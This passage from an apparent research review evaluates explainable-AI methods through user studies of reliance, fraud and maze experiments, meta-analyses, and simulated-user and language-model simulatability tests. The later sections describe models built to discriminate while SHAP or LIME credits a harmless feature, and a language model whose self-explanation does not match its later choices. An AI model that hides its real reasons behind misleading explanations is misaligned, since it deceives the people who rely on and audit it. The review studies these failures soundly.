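The useful explanations significantly reduced errors compared with placebos, but the reduction compared with no explanations was not quite significant. People given placebos and people given useful explanations were equally satisfied with the AI, to within half a point on a seven-point scale. Placebos again did not significantly increase satisfaction with the practice session.

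How closely the ratings tracked test errors depended on what the questions asked. Answers to the satisfaction questions, which included whether people had enjoyed the AI, had almost no correlation with errors (−0.07). People who agreed more that the explanations had helped them understand the scenarios made fewer errors (−0.32). But participants saw their errors after each test question, before they gave any ratings, so they may have credited the explanations for a good score. The useful explanations also rated somewhat higher than the placebos on the questions about understanding, but the result was inconclusive.

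Other studies have mixed results on whether any explanation will please people. Shymanski and colleagues cite a small experiment by Eiband and others in which placebo explanations raised trust in a nutrition app as much as real ones did. By contrast, *Features of Explainability* (2022) reports that people were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual explanations than with causal ones. People who saw only a description, with no explanation, were less satisfied than those given counterfactual explanations but more satisfied than those given causal ones.

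### The dispute over plausibility

In *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023), Jin and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using plausibility to choose or train explanation methods. Many researchers now use it for these purposes. Of the 181 papers in Nauta and colleagues' review that reported a quantitative evaluation, 68 measured plausibility, more than any other property. Some of the 68 asked people for their opinion, and others used localization scores.

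Jin and colleagues argue against plausibility, but they first present the case for it. Plausible explanations are supposed to be easier to understand, make AI more transparent and increase trust. People also judge one another's explanations by how reasonable they sound. And if a model's reasons resemble a person's, the model may have learned sensible features and its predictions may be more reliable.

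They accept that a heatmap over a bee is easier to understand than one over the background, but argue that an explanation can be clear without being plausible. If a classifier identifies bees by the flowers around them, a heatmap with the caption "flower" makes the mistake obvious. They also agree that training a model to use the same features as people may improve its predictions, but point out that this improves the model and not the explanation method.

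Jin and colleagues are mainly concerned about misleading explanations, which make wrong predictions look right. They analysed decisions by 35 neurosurgeons who graded brain tumours with an AI's help and rated from 0 to 10 how well its heatmaps matched their clinical judgement. The average rating was 6.5 when the surgeon's final decision agreed with the AI and 3.8 when it did not. They conclude that plausible explanations make people more likely to accept the AI's advice. Agreement could also have affected the ratings, since a surgeon who already agreed with the AI would be more likely to rate its heatmap highly.

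They also found that, among 16 explanation methods for brain scans, those with higher average plausibility produced misleading explanations more often. This is close to true by definition, because a method that makes all its explanations more plausible also makes more of the explanations for wrong predictions plausible.

The mathematical argument is better. Let A be the AI's accuracy and H the person's accuracy without it. The person accepts the AI's advice with probability q₁ when it is right and q₀ when it is wrong, and otherwise decides alone. If the person's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, then

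Team accuracy = A q₁ + H [A(1 − q₁) + (1 − A)(1 − q₀)].

When plausibility is unrelated to whether the AI is right, q₁ and q₀ are equal and the formula becomes qA + (1 − q)H, a weighted average of A and H, so the team cannot be right more often than the better of the two. With an AI that is right 80% of the time and a person who is right 70% of the time, accepting 90% of the advice gives 79%. If the explanations are more plausible when the AI is right, and the person accepts 95% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong advice, the team reaches 86%.

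The best argument for measuring plausibility is that it can serve as an intermediate measure. Jin and colleagues recommend using it this way, by checking how closely it tracks the accuracy of the AI's decisions. In their earlier work on brain tumours, the correlation was about 0.3 to 0.4. A method with a higher correlation could help people even if its explanations were less plausible on average.

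### What a rating can establish

Ratings are good evidence about things the rater knows and the researcher does not. A loan applicant, for example, is the best judge of whether they could save another $5,000. Ratings are also the right measure when a bank just wants to know which of two letters its customers prefer.

Ratings are much weaker evidence that someone has understood a model. Shymanski and colleagues cite an experiment by Chromik and others in which people rated their own understanding lower after being tested on it. Ratings also cannot establish that an explanation is faithful, because the people giving them cannot see what drives the model. Applicants' dislike of the table with "time of application" at the top is therefore no reason to doubt a metric that scores the table as faithful.

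Low ratings matter more for properties that researchers want mainly for the user's benefit, such as sparsity and proximity. Researchers usually keep a counterfactual's changes few and small because they expect people to find them easier to read and carry out. If people consistently gave higher ratings to counterfactuals with more changes, that reason would look weaker, unless tests showed that people acted more successfully on those with fewer changes.

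## Studies of decisions made with explanations

The most direct way to test whether explanations are useful is to have people make decisions with an AI's advice, show only some of them an explanation, and check whether those people make better decisions. The result can depend on how the experimenter defines "better".

### Accuracy, speed and reliance

Most experimenters measure how often the final decision is right, and some also measure how long it takes. Accuracy has to be compared with a baseline. A person helped by an AI may be more accurate than the same person alone, which researchers call augmentation, but still less accurate than the AI alone. The pair achieves synergy, or complementary performance, only if it is more accurate than both the person alone and the AI alone.

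Researchers measure reliance by how people respond to the AI's advice. Overreliance is the share of the AI's wrong answers that people accept, and underreliance is the share of its right answers that they reject. If participants record their own answer before seeing the advice, the experimenter can also analyze just the cases where the two disagree. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses two ratios for this. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch when they were wrong and the AI is right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their answer when they were right and the AI is wrong. Ideally, both ratios equal 1.

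Suppose a loan officer and an AI each judge the same 100 applications. Both are right on 60 and both are wrong on 10. Only the AI is right on 20, and only the officer is right on the other 10. Alone, the officer would get 70 right and the AI 80. The officer then sees the AI's advice and can switch in the 30 cases where they disagree.

| | Advice only | Advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Switches when the AI is right (20 cases) | 12 | 14 |
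| Switches when the AI is wrong (10 cases) | 6 | 8 |
| Right advice accepted (of 80) | 90% | 92.5% |
| Overreliance: wrong advice accepted (of 20) | 80% | 90% |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| **Final decisions that are right** | **76** | **76** |

The explanation leads the officer to correct two more mistakes and make two new ones, so accuracy does not change. An experimenter who recorded only how often the officer switched would see switching rise from 60% to 73% of disagreements, but could not tell whether the rise helped or hurt accuracy. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that researchers therefore often measure reliance on good and bad advice separately. They have not agreed on how to do this, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) finds little research on whether the measures are valid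 across fields.

An officer who always knew which of the two answers was right would get 90. But someone who knew only the answers could do no better than 80, by always following the AI. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) uses this second kind of benchmark, the best possible combination of the person's prediction and the AI's.

### An AI about as accurate as the person

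If an AI is much more accurate than the people it advises, an explanation can raise their accuracy just by leading them to accept all of the AI's advice. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists eight earlier studies in which this could have happened, because the AI alone did better than people with its help.

One study used questions that the AI answered about as accurately as an unaided person. In it, 1,626 crowd workers judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was correct on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. One group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation, which highlighted influential words in the reviews or gave a short written argument for the logic questions. Participants learned after each answer whether they were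 right.

The pairs achieved synergy on all three tasks, both with and without explanations. On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw the words that supported its answer. None of the explanations significantly improved accuracy on any task. For beer reviews, this is good evidence of little or no benefit. Each group had about 100 people whose scores varied little, so the results are consistent with a gain of about one percentage point at most.

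As with the loan officer, explaining the AI's answer on beer reviews and logic questions tended to help people when the answer was right and hurt them when it was wrong, which the average doesn't show. On book reviews, explanations helped people even when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes about books were obvious, so participants learned to trust the AI less.

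This was a demanding comparison, because people can already tell from a confidence score when the AI is unsure. Explanations might have done better if compared with the AI's answer alone. But most models can produce a confidence score with almost no extra work, so an explanation that adds nothing to the score has little practical value for this purpose.

### A placebo for choosing between models

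A developer may need to choose between two models instead of deciding whether to accept one model's advice. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) gave 796 crowd workers a version of this task. In each of ten trials, participants saw explanations of two models that predicted the price of an Airbnb listing in New York, and had to choose the model that would be more accurate in general. One model was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings, so the New York model was the right choice.

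The explanations were bar charts of the most important features. Some participants saw SHAP values, and others saw the coefficients of ridge or lasso regression, two kinds of linear model. The control group saw placebo explanations made of random numbers. The "sparse" data had eight more features than the "dense" data, most of them yes-or-no categories. The table shows the share of correct choices.

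| Explanation | Dense data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge regression | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso regression | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

Without the placebo group, a score of 60% on the sparse data might have looked like a modest success. Dinu and colleagues suggest that people given useless explanations chose the model with the smaller error on the listing in front of them. That rule would give 50% on the dense data and 60% on the sparse data, almost exactly what the placebo group scored.

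SHAP outperformed the placebo by 9 points on the sparse data but by only 3 on the dense data. The ridge coefficients did 13 points worse than random numbers on the sparse data, even though they were the model's own coefficients and so about as faithful as an explanation can be. The groups saw different underlying models, so the explanation method may not account for the whole difference. Accuracy varied more between the ten listings than between most of the experimental conditions.

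### Fraud analysts and their own work

Crowd workers may not use explanations the way professionals do. After inventing SHAP, Lundberg worked with other colleagues on a study in which five anaesthetists predicted which patients would soon have too little oxygen in their blood. Bansal and colleagues report the chance of ranking a patient who would have this problem above one who would not. It was 0.66 for the doctors alone, 0.78 for the doctors with the AI and its SHAP explanations, and 0.81 for the AI alone. But Amarasinghe and colleagues point out that no doctors saw the AI's prediction without an explanation, so the doctors' improvement may have come entirely from the prediction.

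The first fraud study, by Jesus and colleagues, did include that comparison. Its three analysts took an average of 60 seconds per transaction with the data alone, 45 when they also saw the model's score, and 43 to 50 when an explanation was added to the score. They were most accurate with the data alone, least accurate with the score but no explanation, and in between with both. Explanations appeared to restore some of the accuracy lost by showing the score.

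Amarasinghe and colleagues kept the retailer and the explanation methods when they repeated the study at the real fraud rate of 15% and measured money lost. They also made three other changes:

- *Choices*: analysts could pass a suspicious transaction to a senior colleague, as they can at work, instead of having to approve or decline it.
- *Controls*: some explanations listed random features, and others listed irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the transaction's timestamp.
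- *Sample*: each condition had 500 transactions, up from 200 or 300.

To calculate the money lost, let D be the value of the legitimate orders that analysts decline, F the value of the frauds they approve and L the value of all legitimate orders. Then

Percent dollar regret = 100 × (0.8 D + 3 F) / (4 L).

The researchers assumed that a satisfied customer would later spend three times the value of the order, so a legitimate $100 order is worth $400. Declining it has a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the later $300, for an expected loss of $80. Approving a fraudulent $100 order costs $300 in lost goods, fees and encouragement to other fraudsters. These weights are rough estimates, based partly on conversations with the analysts.

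| Information shown | Money lost | Seconds per decision | Accuracy | Fraud caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 79 | 76.6% | 48.6% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51 | 82.2% | 49.3% |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 67 | 81.9% | 38.4% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 | 80.9% | 40.5% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 58 | 83.2% | 38.7% |
| With random features | 9.0% | 56 | 82.7% | 38.7% |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62 | 81.2% | 29.9% |

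In the new study, the score made analysts more accurate, whereas in the first it had made them less accurate. Explanations brought no significant improvement over the score on any measure, and overall they slowed the analysts down. Real explanations did no better than random or irrelevant ones. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe the accuracy gain from explanations in the first study as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues had reported that it was not. The new study therefore reversed the finding that the score lowered accuracy, but not an established benefit of explanations. Because the score no longer lowered accuracy, explanations had no such loss to offset.

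The table also shows why the outcome measure matters, since analysts were most accurate with LIME but lost the most money with it. Approving every transaction would have been right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition. If all orders had the same value, approving everything would also have lost about 13% of the possible revenue.

The times include an assumed ten minutes for each transaction that an analyst passed on. Analysts passed on 5.9% of transactions when they had only the data and 2.2% when they also had the score. This difference accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds that the score saved.

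The study could easily have missed a moderate effect on losses, since each condition contained only about 75 frauds. The analysts also saw the real explanations before the random and irrelevant ones, so practice could have affected the comparison. The safest conclusion is that these explanations had no large benefit for these analysts.

The analysts could tell good explanations from bad. They were sure of their decision 24% of the time with the score and 27% to 36% with a real explanation, and they rated the information much lower when the explanation was random or irrelevant. The quality of their decisions did not follow the same pattern. In interviews, one analyst said that explanations could point to parts of the data worth checking. Another stopped using any that did not make sense, and a third double-checked them, which took time.

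### Explanations that help people check the answer

When checking an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, people have little reason to check it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this idea with mazes. Participants had to work out which of four exits they could reach from the start, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The explanation highlighted the AI's route. When the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so anyone who traced it would find the mistake.

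In mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, the highlighted route did not detectably reduce overreliance, although the researchers had expected it to help in the larger mazes. In 50-by-50 mazes, people shown the highlighted route accepted fewer wrong answers and were more accurate overall. A later experiment with 114 new people confirmed the reduction in overreliance. They also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

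Some participants saw the same route as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right". They accepted more wrong answers than people who saw the route highlighted, and about as many as people who saw no explanation. In another version, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong answer. But only 15 people saw this version, and each saw just three wrong answers.

This is good evidence that explanations can reduce overreliance, and it is consistent with their failure to do so elsewhere. A highlighted route lets people check the answer itself. The bank's table of feature attributions doesn't, because an applicant's credit score can be the main reason for a refusal whether or not the refusal is a mistake.

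Information can help people with a task without explaining the model. Chen and Talwalkar (2023), in *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, describe an experiment on a simplified version of matching conference papers to reviewers. Highlights from popular explanation methods made participants more confident but led to significantly worse decisions than the model's scores alone. Highlights of passages shared by the documents being compared led to better decisions than the scores alone. These highlights described the documents, not the model's reasoning, so the criterion of faithfulness to the model did not apply to them.

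### Averages across many experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They measured effects with Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. People with an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The pair tended to outperform the better of the two when the person alone was better than the AI alone (g = 0.46), and to do worse than the better of the two when the AI alone was better (g = −0.54).

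Whether the AI explained its answers made no significant difference, and the paper suggests that researchers give explanations less attention. That suggestion goes further than the evidence supports, because the analysis pooled good and bad explanations and mostly compared experiments that also differed in task, people and AI. An average near zero could result from benefits in some settings and harm in others.

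In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) looked for such a difference in the same studies. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. Among results with explanations, the average g for synergy was 0.30 with this feedback and −0.31 without it. Berger and colleagues suggest that people need feedback to learn when an explained answer is reliable.

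The idea is plausible, but the positive figure is based on 24 results and its margin of error includes zero. None of the studies assigned feedback at random. The figures also compare human-AI pairs with the better partner working alone, so they don't show whether pairs do better with explanations than without them. Bansal and colleagues gave feedback after every answer and found synergy, but it was just as large without explanations.

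Newer evidence on generative AI looks more favourable to explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, with 1,955 results. The gain from using an AI, compared with working alone, was larger when the AI explained its answers (p = 0.002). It was also larger for people who were not crowd workers, so crowd experiments may not predict what professionals will do.

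The researchers call these comparisons exploratory and did not correct for multiple comparisons. The AIs that gave explanations may also have been better or had easier tasks. A language model's explanation also often contains facts and arguments that help with the task. In the experiment on architectural styles by Spitzer and colleagues, GPT-4o's explanations described features of the building that people could look for. Such text can be useful even if it contains no true information about how the model reached its answer.

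### Evidence about formal properties

Few of these experimenters scored their explanations for faithfulness, stability or any other formal property, so the results cannot show whether a better score leads to better decisions. Jesus and colleagues came closest to such scoring by measuring how varied the explanations were. LIME's explanations used only 34 of the 111 available features, while TreeInterpreter's used 107, and one feature appeared in 90% of LIME's explanations. The analysts rated LIME as less helpful for working quickly, but their accuracy did not differ significantly between the two methods. Variety may therefore have affected their opinions of the explanations more than their decisions.

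Some control conditions are informative even without faithfulness scores. Random features contain no information about why the model gave its score, so a faithfulness metric would have ranked them far below SHAP. Yet the fraud analysts decided about as well with random features as with SHAP. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar result with placebo heatmaps. In some of Bansal and colleagues' conditions, one of the researchers chose the most convincing phrases in each review without regard to what had influenced the classifier. More people rated these explanations useful than rated the AI's own useful, but their decisions were no better.

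In the maze experiments, the highlighted route and the written directions described the same path in different formats. Only one of them reduced overreliance, but any metric that scored only the content would have rated them equally. Faithfulness may still matter to decisions. Baer and colleagues showed that it affects how well people predict an AI, but they did not ask anyone to decide whether to take the AI's advice.

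An experiment that varied faithfulness in small steps would be hard to run with professionals. The second fraud study's seven conditions required 3,500 reviews, or about 45 hours of work, from the only three analysts available. The study still covered only one retailer, one model and one explanation format (a list of six features). The transactions were mainly ones the model was unsure about, since the system automatically approved or declined most of the others. The analysts normally receive regular feedback on their mistakes but got none during the experiment, so it cannot show whether they would have learned to use the explanations better.

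## Tests in which a model stands in for the user

Studies with people are too slow and expensive for testing dozens of explanation methods. Some researchers therefore have a second model perform the participant's task first, and use its accuracy to predict which explanations will help people.

Suppose a bank wants to know whether SHAP tables would help loan officers predict whether a higher income would raise an applicant's score. A researcher takes a few hundred applications, raises the income in each and records whether the score goes up. The researcher then trains a learning algorithm, called an agent, on these results and what an officer would see (the application, its score and the SHAP table), and trains a second agent on the same material without the tables. If the agent with the tables does much better on new applications, the tables contain information that helps with this task,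 though an officer might still fail to notice or use it.

### Agents trained on a task

Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, named this procedure SimEvals and compared agents with people on three tasks. For forward simulation, they used Hase and Bansal's published human results. For each of the other two tasks, they recruited 80 crowd workers, 20 for each kind of information. The workers practised on 15 cases with feedback and then answered 15 more without it.

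In the counterfactual task, workers saw a piece of furniture's height, length and price, and said whether the pricing model would give a longer one a higher price. In the data-bug task, they studied charts from a model that predicted incomes, and judged whether someone had filled in missing ages in its training data with the average age. GAM, one of the explanations, is a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature, so the curves explain it. The agents' results below are for the largest amount of data they received.

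| Task | Information shown | Agent's accuracy | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | No explanation | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| | Anchor | 93.7% | 75.8% |
| | LIME | 100% | 81.9% |
| Counterfactual | No explanation | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| Data bug | Predictions only | 67.3% | 40.7% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
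| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |

The large gaps between agents reappeared among people, even though LIME was best for one of the new tasks and poor for the other. LIME suits the furniture task because it fits a straight line to the model's behaviour around one item, so the sign of the number for length usually shows which way the price would move as length increases. SHAP compares the item with the average, and Kumar and colleagues had already argued that people cannot tell from this comparison which way to change a feature.

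Small differences in the agents' performance did not show up in the human workers' performance. On the furniture task, agents did slightly better with SHAP than with no explanation, while workers did slightly worse, though neither difference means much. Agents and workers also performed at very different levels. The agent was almost perfect with LIME, but only some of the workers learned to use it.

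In the pilot studies, people had problems that the agents could not have had. They struggled with three or more features, so the researchers cut the furniture data to two. In an early version of the instructions, the researchers explained that a positive importance score meant that a measurement contributed to a high price. Many participants took this to mean that increasing the measurement would raise the price, and applied that rule instead of learning from the feedback. The agents received only numbers, so the wording of the instructions would not have affected their accuracy.

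The result also depends on the choice of agent. With LIME explanations, the main agent (a neural network) scored 92.9% on the furniture task after four examples. An agent built from decision trees scored only 48% after 16 examples, but 99.6% after 64. People practised on 15 examples, so the two agents would have led to opposite forecasts for an experiment of that length.

*A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) applied SimEvals to the fraud task that Amarasinghe and colleagues had studied. Like the analysts, the agents showed no significant difference between the three explanation methods. This agreement is weak support for SimEvals, because both tests could have missed a moderate difference.

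A poor result in simulation is often more informative than a good one. If an agent with plenty of data cannot do the task from an explanation, the explanation probably lacks the necessary information. A person would have to supply it from elsewhere, which people can sometimes do, especially with images. A good result doesn't establish that people could do the task from the same explanation. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, concludes that simulation cannot yet replace people, partly because cognitive biases affect people's decisions.

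### Simulating properties instead of methods

SimEvals can pick LIME over SHAP for a task without identifying which property made the difference. Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, built explanations to have chosen properties and simulated those instead. Each explanation was a list of feature weights **w**, which they selected by solving

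minimise faithfulness loss(**w**), subject to property loss(**w**) = 0.

The result is the most faithful explanation that fully has the required property. A sparse explanation gives most features a weight of zero, and a robust one stays the same for similar inputs. For one of the models, the robust explanation gave the features the same weights for two different inputs, while the purely faithful explanation changed the first feature's weight from −1 to 0.

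The simulated user was a decision tree trained on ten examples, with a maximum depth of two. To imitate human limits, the researchers rounded its numbers to one significant figure. In one version, it also combined only the two largest weights with the inputs, as a person in a hurry might.

In one study, researchers ran 18 combinations of task, model and simulated user, chose four that showed clear differences, and repeated those with human participants. The participants read about aliens, and the explanations were presented as advice from an "alien researcher".

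| Task | What the participant decided | Best in simulation | Result with all participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden features | Whether a doctor had used a trait that was off limits | Faithful | Faithful beat all three alternatives |
| Counterfactual simulation | Whether a changed measurement would raise or lower a risk score | Robust | Robust clearly beat only sparse |
| Forward simulation | Whether the model would call an alien healthy | Faithful or sparse | Faithful beat sparse and robust combined |
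| Forward simulation under time pressure | The same | Sparse | No significant differences |

The simulated results make sense. A faithful explanation gives a small weight to a forbidden trait that had a small influence, and a sparse explanation may omit it. In the counterfactual task, the risk score followed a general trend with small ups and downs. The most faithful weights described the slope at one point, which could wrongly predict the effect of a larger change, whereas the robust weights described the trend.

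Simulation predicted 17 differences between pairs of explanations, and 7 were significant among all participants. None was significantly reversed. Nofshin and colleagues emphasise the better-performing half of each group, in which 13 of the 17 were significant. That figure overstates the agreement, because removing the low scores from each group reduces the spread of the rest and makes small differences look more reliable. It also left about five people per group. The researchers had already excluded 131 of 287 recruits for failing comprehension checks, and had picked many of the test questions because the simulated user answered them correctly only with the best explanation. The study therefore shows that simulation can predict the results of people who use explanations much as the simulated user does, but it is less clear how well it predicts the results of other people.

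A simulation can correctly predict which explanations will help users but be wrong about why. Here, the simulation favoured robust explanations for the counterfactual task because of the information in them, but some participants given these explanations did well by ignoring them and working out the rule from the training examples. Nofshin and colleagues suggest that explanations that never changed were easier to ignore.

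### Nearest neighbours as the reader

A simpler stand-in needs no training examples for a particular task. AXE, a metric from Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, scores a feature attribution by how well its top features predict the model's output. For each input xᵢ, the procedure takes the n features with the largest attributions, finds the k most similar cases in the data using only those features, and predicts the output ŷᵢ that most of these cases received from the model m. The score over N inputs is the share of correct predictions:

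AXE = (1/N) Σ 1[ŷᵢ = m(xᵢ)].

In the paper's example, the data form four clusters centred on (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2), and the model outputs 1 whenever the first feature is positive. If an explanation for an input at (2, 2) ranks the first feature highest, nearly all the neighbours found have an output of 1, so the prediction is right. If it ranks the second feature highest, the neighbours come from both upper clusters, half with an output of 1 and half with 0, so the prediction is no better than chance.

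AXE never runs the model on artificial inputs, which protects it from models designed to behave differently on them. Rawal and colleagues built ten such models that discriminated by race or sex while SHAP or LIME attributed their decisions to a harmless feature. AXE scored the correct explanation higher than the false one for all ten. A metric that altered the important features failed to do so for three, and one that altered the unimportant features failed for seven.

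This success depends on the harmless feature being a poor substitute for the protected one. The earlier model outputs x₁ and ignores its exact copy, x₂. Cases with the same x₂ also have the same x₁ and the same output, so an explanation that wrongly names x₂ gets a perfect score. If postcode and ethnicity were perfectly correlated, an auditor could not use AXE to find out which of them the bank's model used.

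Rawal and colleagues cite user studies in which good explanations helped people predict a model's outputs to justify AXE, but their tests had no participants. The nearest-neighbour model is also an odd stand-in for a loan applicant. It uses a dataset of other people's decisions, which the applicant cannot see, but not the signs of the attributions. Reversing every plus and minus in the bank's table would therefore mislead the applicant without changing the AXE score.

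### Language models that explain themselves

When a language model explains an answer in prose, a second model can read the explanation and predict what the first will answer next. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) introduced a measure of this called counterfactual simulatability. In one example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Muslim-majority countries do not commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 answered that it is not.

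For each explanation, the researchers had language models write related questions. Readers then inferred the model's answer to each one, or marked it as impossible to infer. If C is the set of questions that readers could answer, then

Precision = (questions in C where the reader's inference matches the model's answer) / |C|,

Generality = 1 − (average similarity between pairs of questions in C).

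With human readers and yes-or-no questions, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4. The correlation between precision and how plausible people found the explanations was close to zero (0.01 to 0.02). Each explanation's precision was measured with only about six questions, so noise would have weakened any correlation, but a strong one should still have been visible. Training models to give explanations that people like may therefore do little to make the explanations more predictive.

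In a second task, the model chose the better of two replies to a post, and GPT-4 replaced the human readers. Chen, Zhong and colleagues justified this by showing that GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. But people agreed only weakly on this task. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.27 between people and 0.30 between people and GPT-4. Agreement was higher on the yes-or-no questions, at 0.50 between people and 0.49 between people and GPT-4.

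Precision has no comparison without an explanation, and a reader who simply expected GPT-4 to give the right answer might also do well. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, added that comparison. Their measure is

Normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If explanations raise a predictor's accuracy from 80% to 86%, they remove 6 of the 20 points of error, for a gain of 0.30. The team tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differed in one or two features. Five language models, most of them among the 18, acted as predictors. Every model's explanations helped, with gains between 0.11 and 0.37. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations of the same answers by other models, even stronger ones, so they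 seem to contain some information about the model that wrote them.

In about 5% to 15% of cases, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. For instance, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, with the explanation that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the sexes were reversed, it chose to swerve. However, misleading explanations may not account for every failure. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model can answer the same question differently on different runs, and Mayne and colleagues collected only one answer per question.

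Much of what a predictor learns from an explanation may be about the task rather than the model. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had GPT-5-mini predict how three small models would answer questions about a passage. The table shows the change in the percentage of exactly correct predictions.

| Explanation of the model's previous answer | Change in accuracy (points) |
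|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | +18 to +24 |
| The sentence with the highest attribution | +10 to +17 |
| A justification written after the answer | +3 to +4 |
| A fluent rewriting of the top attribution | +2 |
| The word or phrase with the highest attribution | −1 to +1 |

Step-by-step reasoning from one of the models, Llama, raised accuracy by 24 points for Llama's own answers and by an average of 18 points for the other models' answers. About three quarters of the benefit therefore did not depend on the reasoning coming from the model that gave the answer. For example, the reasoning often pointed out that the passage did not mention something.

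### When people read the same explanations

An earlier experiment by the same researchers, reported in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), compared language models with people. Explanations raised a weaker language-model judge's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by 15. On a subset of the questions, 28 volunteers' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4% when they saw GPT-4's explanations. That is about 15 more right answers out of 700, which could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale.

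The contrast is probably smaller than it appears from these numbers. The judges could decline to answer when they found no basis for a prediction, whereas people always had to guess. Without explanations, the weaker judge scored only 40.5% on one set of yes-or-no questions, which suggests that refusals counted as errors. Its later gain may then come partly from declining less often. Still, on the questions that people also answered, the judge's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. That is poor support for using the judge in place of people, and a test with judges alone would have missed the rise in unjustified confidence.

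The volunteers' comments help explain the small gain. They did well when the explanation included a rule they could apply directly to the next question, but had to guess when the next question changed a condition that the explanation did not cover. Some abandoned a correct prediction because of a persuasive detail that turned out not to matter.

### Simulators that bypass the explanation

A strong language model may also predict another model's output without using the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in ConSim, a 2025 test in which a language model learns about a text classifier from examples and explanations, then predicts the classifier's labels for new texts. The classifier mislabels half of the test texts, so a language model that always gave the true label would score 50%.

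With no examples and no explanations, the simulator scored above 70% on several datasets. It must have shared at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, presumably because the same texts were hard for both. Adding explanations helped little. For a classifier that sorted biographies by profession, one explanation linked "dentist" to words such as "teeth" and "D.D.S.", while another counted "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against it. The simulator scored 71.2% with both. Explicitly telling it to imitate the classifier generally lowered its score. Explanations helped most clearly on texts labelled with similar emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the simulator could not easily solve the task without them.

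ConSim addresses this by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_0", so that the simulator has to learn what they mean. Poché and colleagues showed that this creates another shortcut. They wrote an explanation that only named the predicted class, such as "surgeon" for Class_0. It did not describe how the classifier worked, yet it beat every real method because it revealed what the label stood for. They recommend including an explanation like this in every such test, much as experimenters include placebo explanations in studies with people. They also recommend using more of the classifier's mistakes as test cases.

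### Descriptions of neurons and imitated ratings

The same method can score descriptions of a network's parts. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 read texts that activated a neuron in the older model GPT-2 and describe what the neuron responded to. GPT-4 then used only the description to predict the neuron's activation on each word of other texts, and the score was based on how well the predictions correlated with the real activations. Most descriptions scored poorly, though more than 1,000 of the roughly 300,000 neurons had one that scored at least 0.8. People tended to prefer the higher-scoring descriptions, but this does not show that they could use them to predict the activations themselves. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) found that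 even the most confident descriptions had high error rates, and that the neurons had little or no causal influence on how the model used the concepts described.

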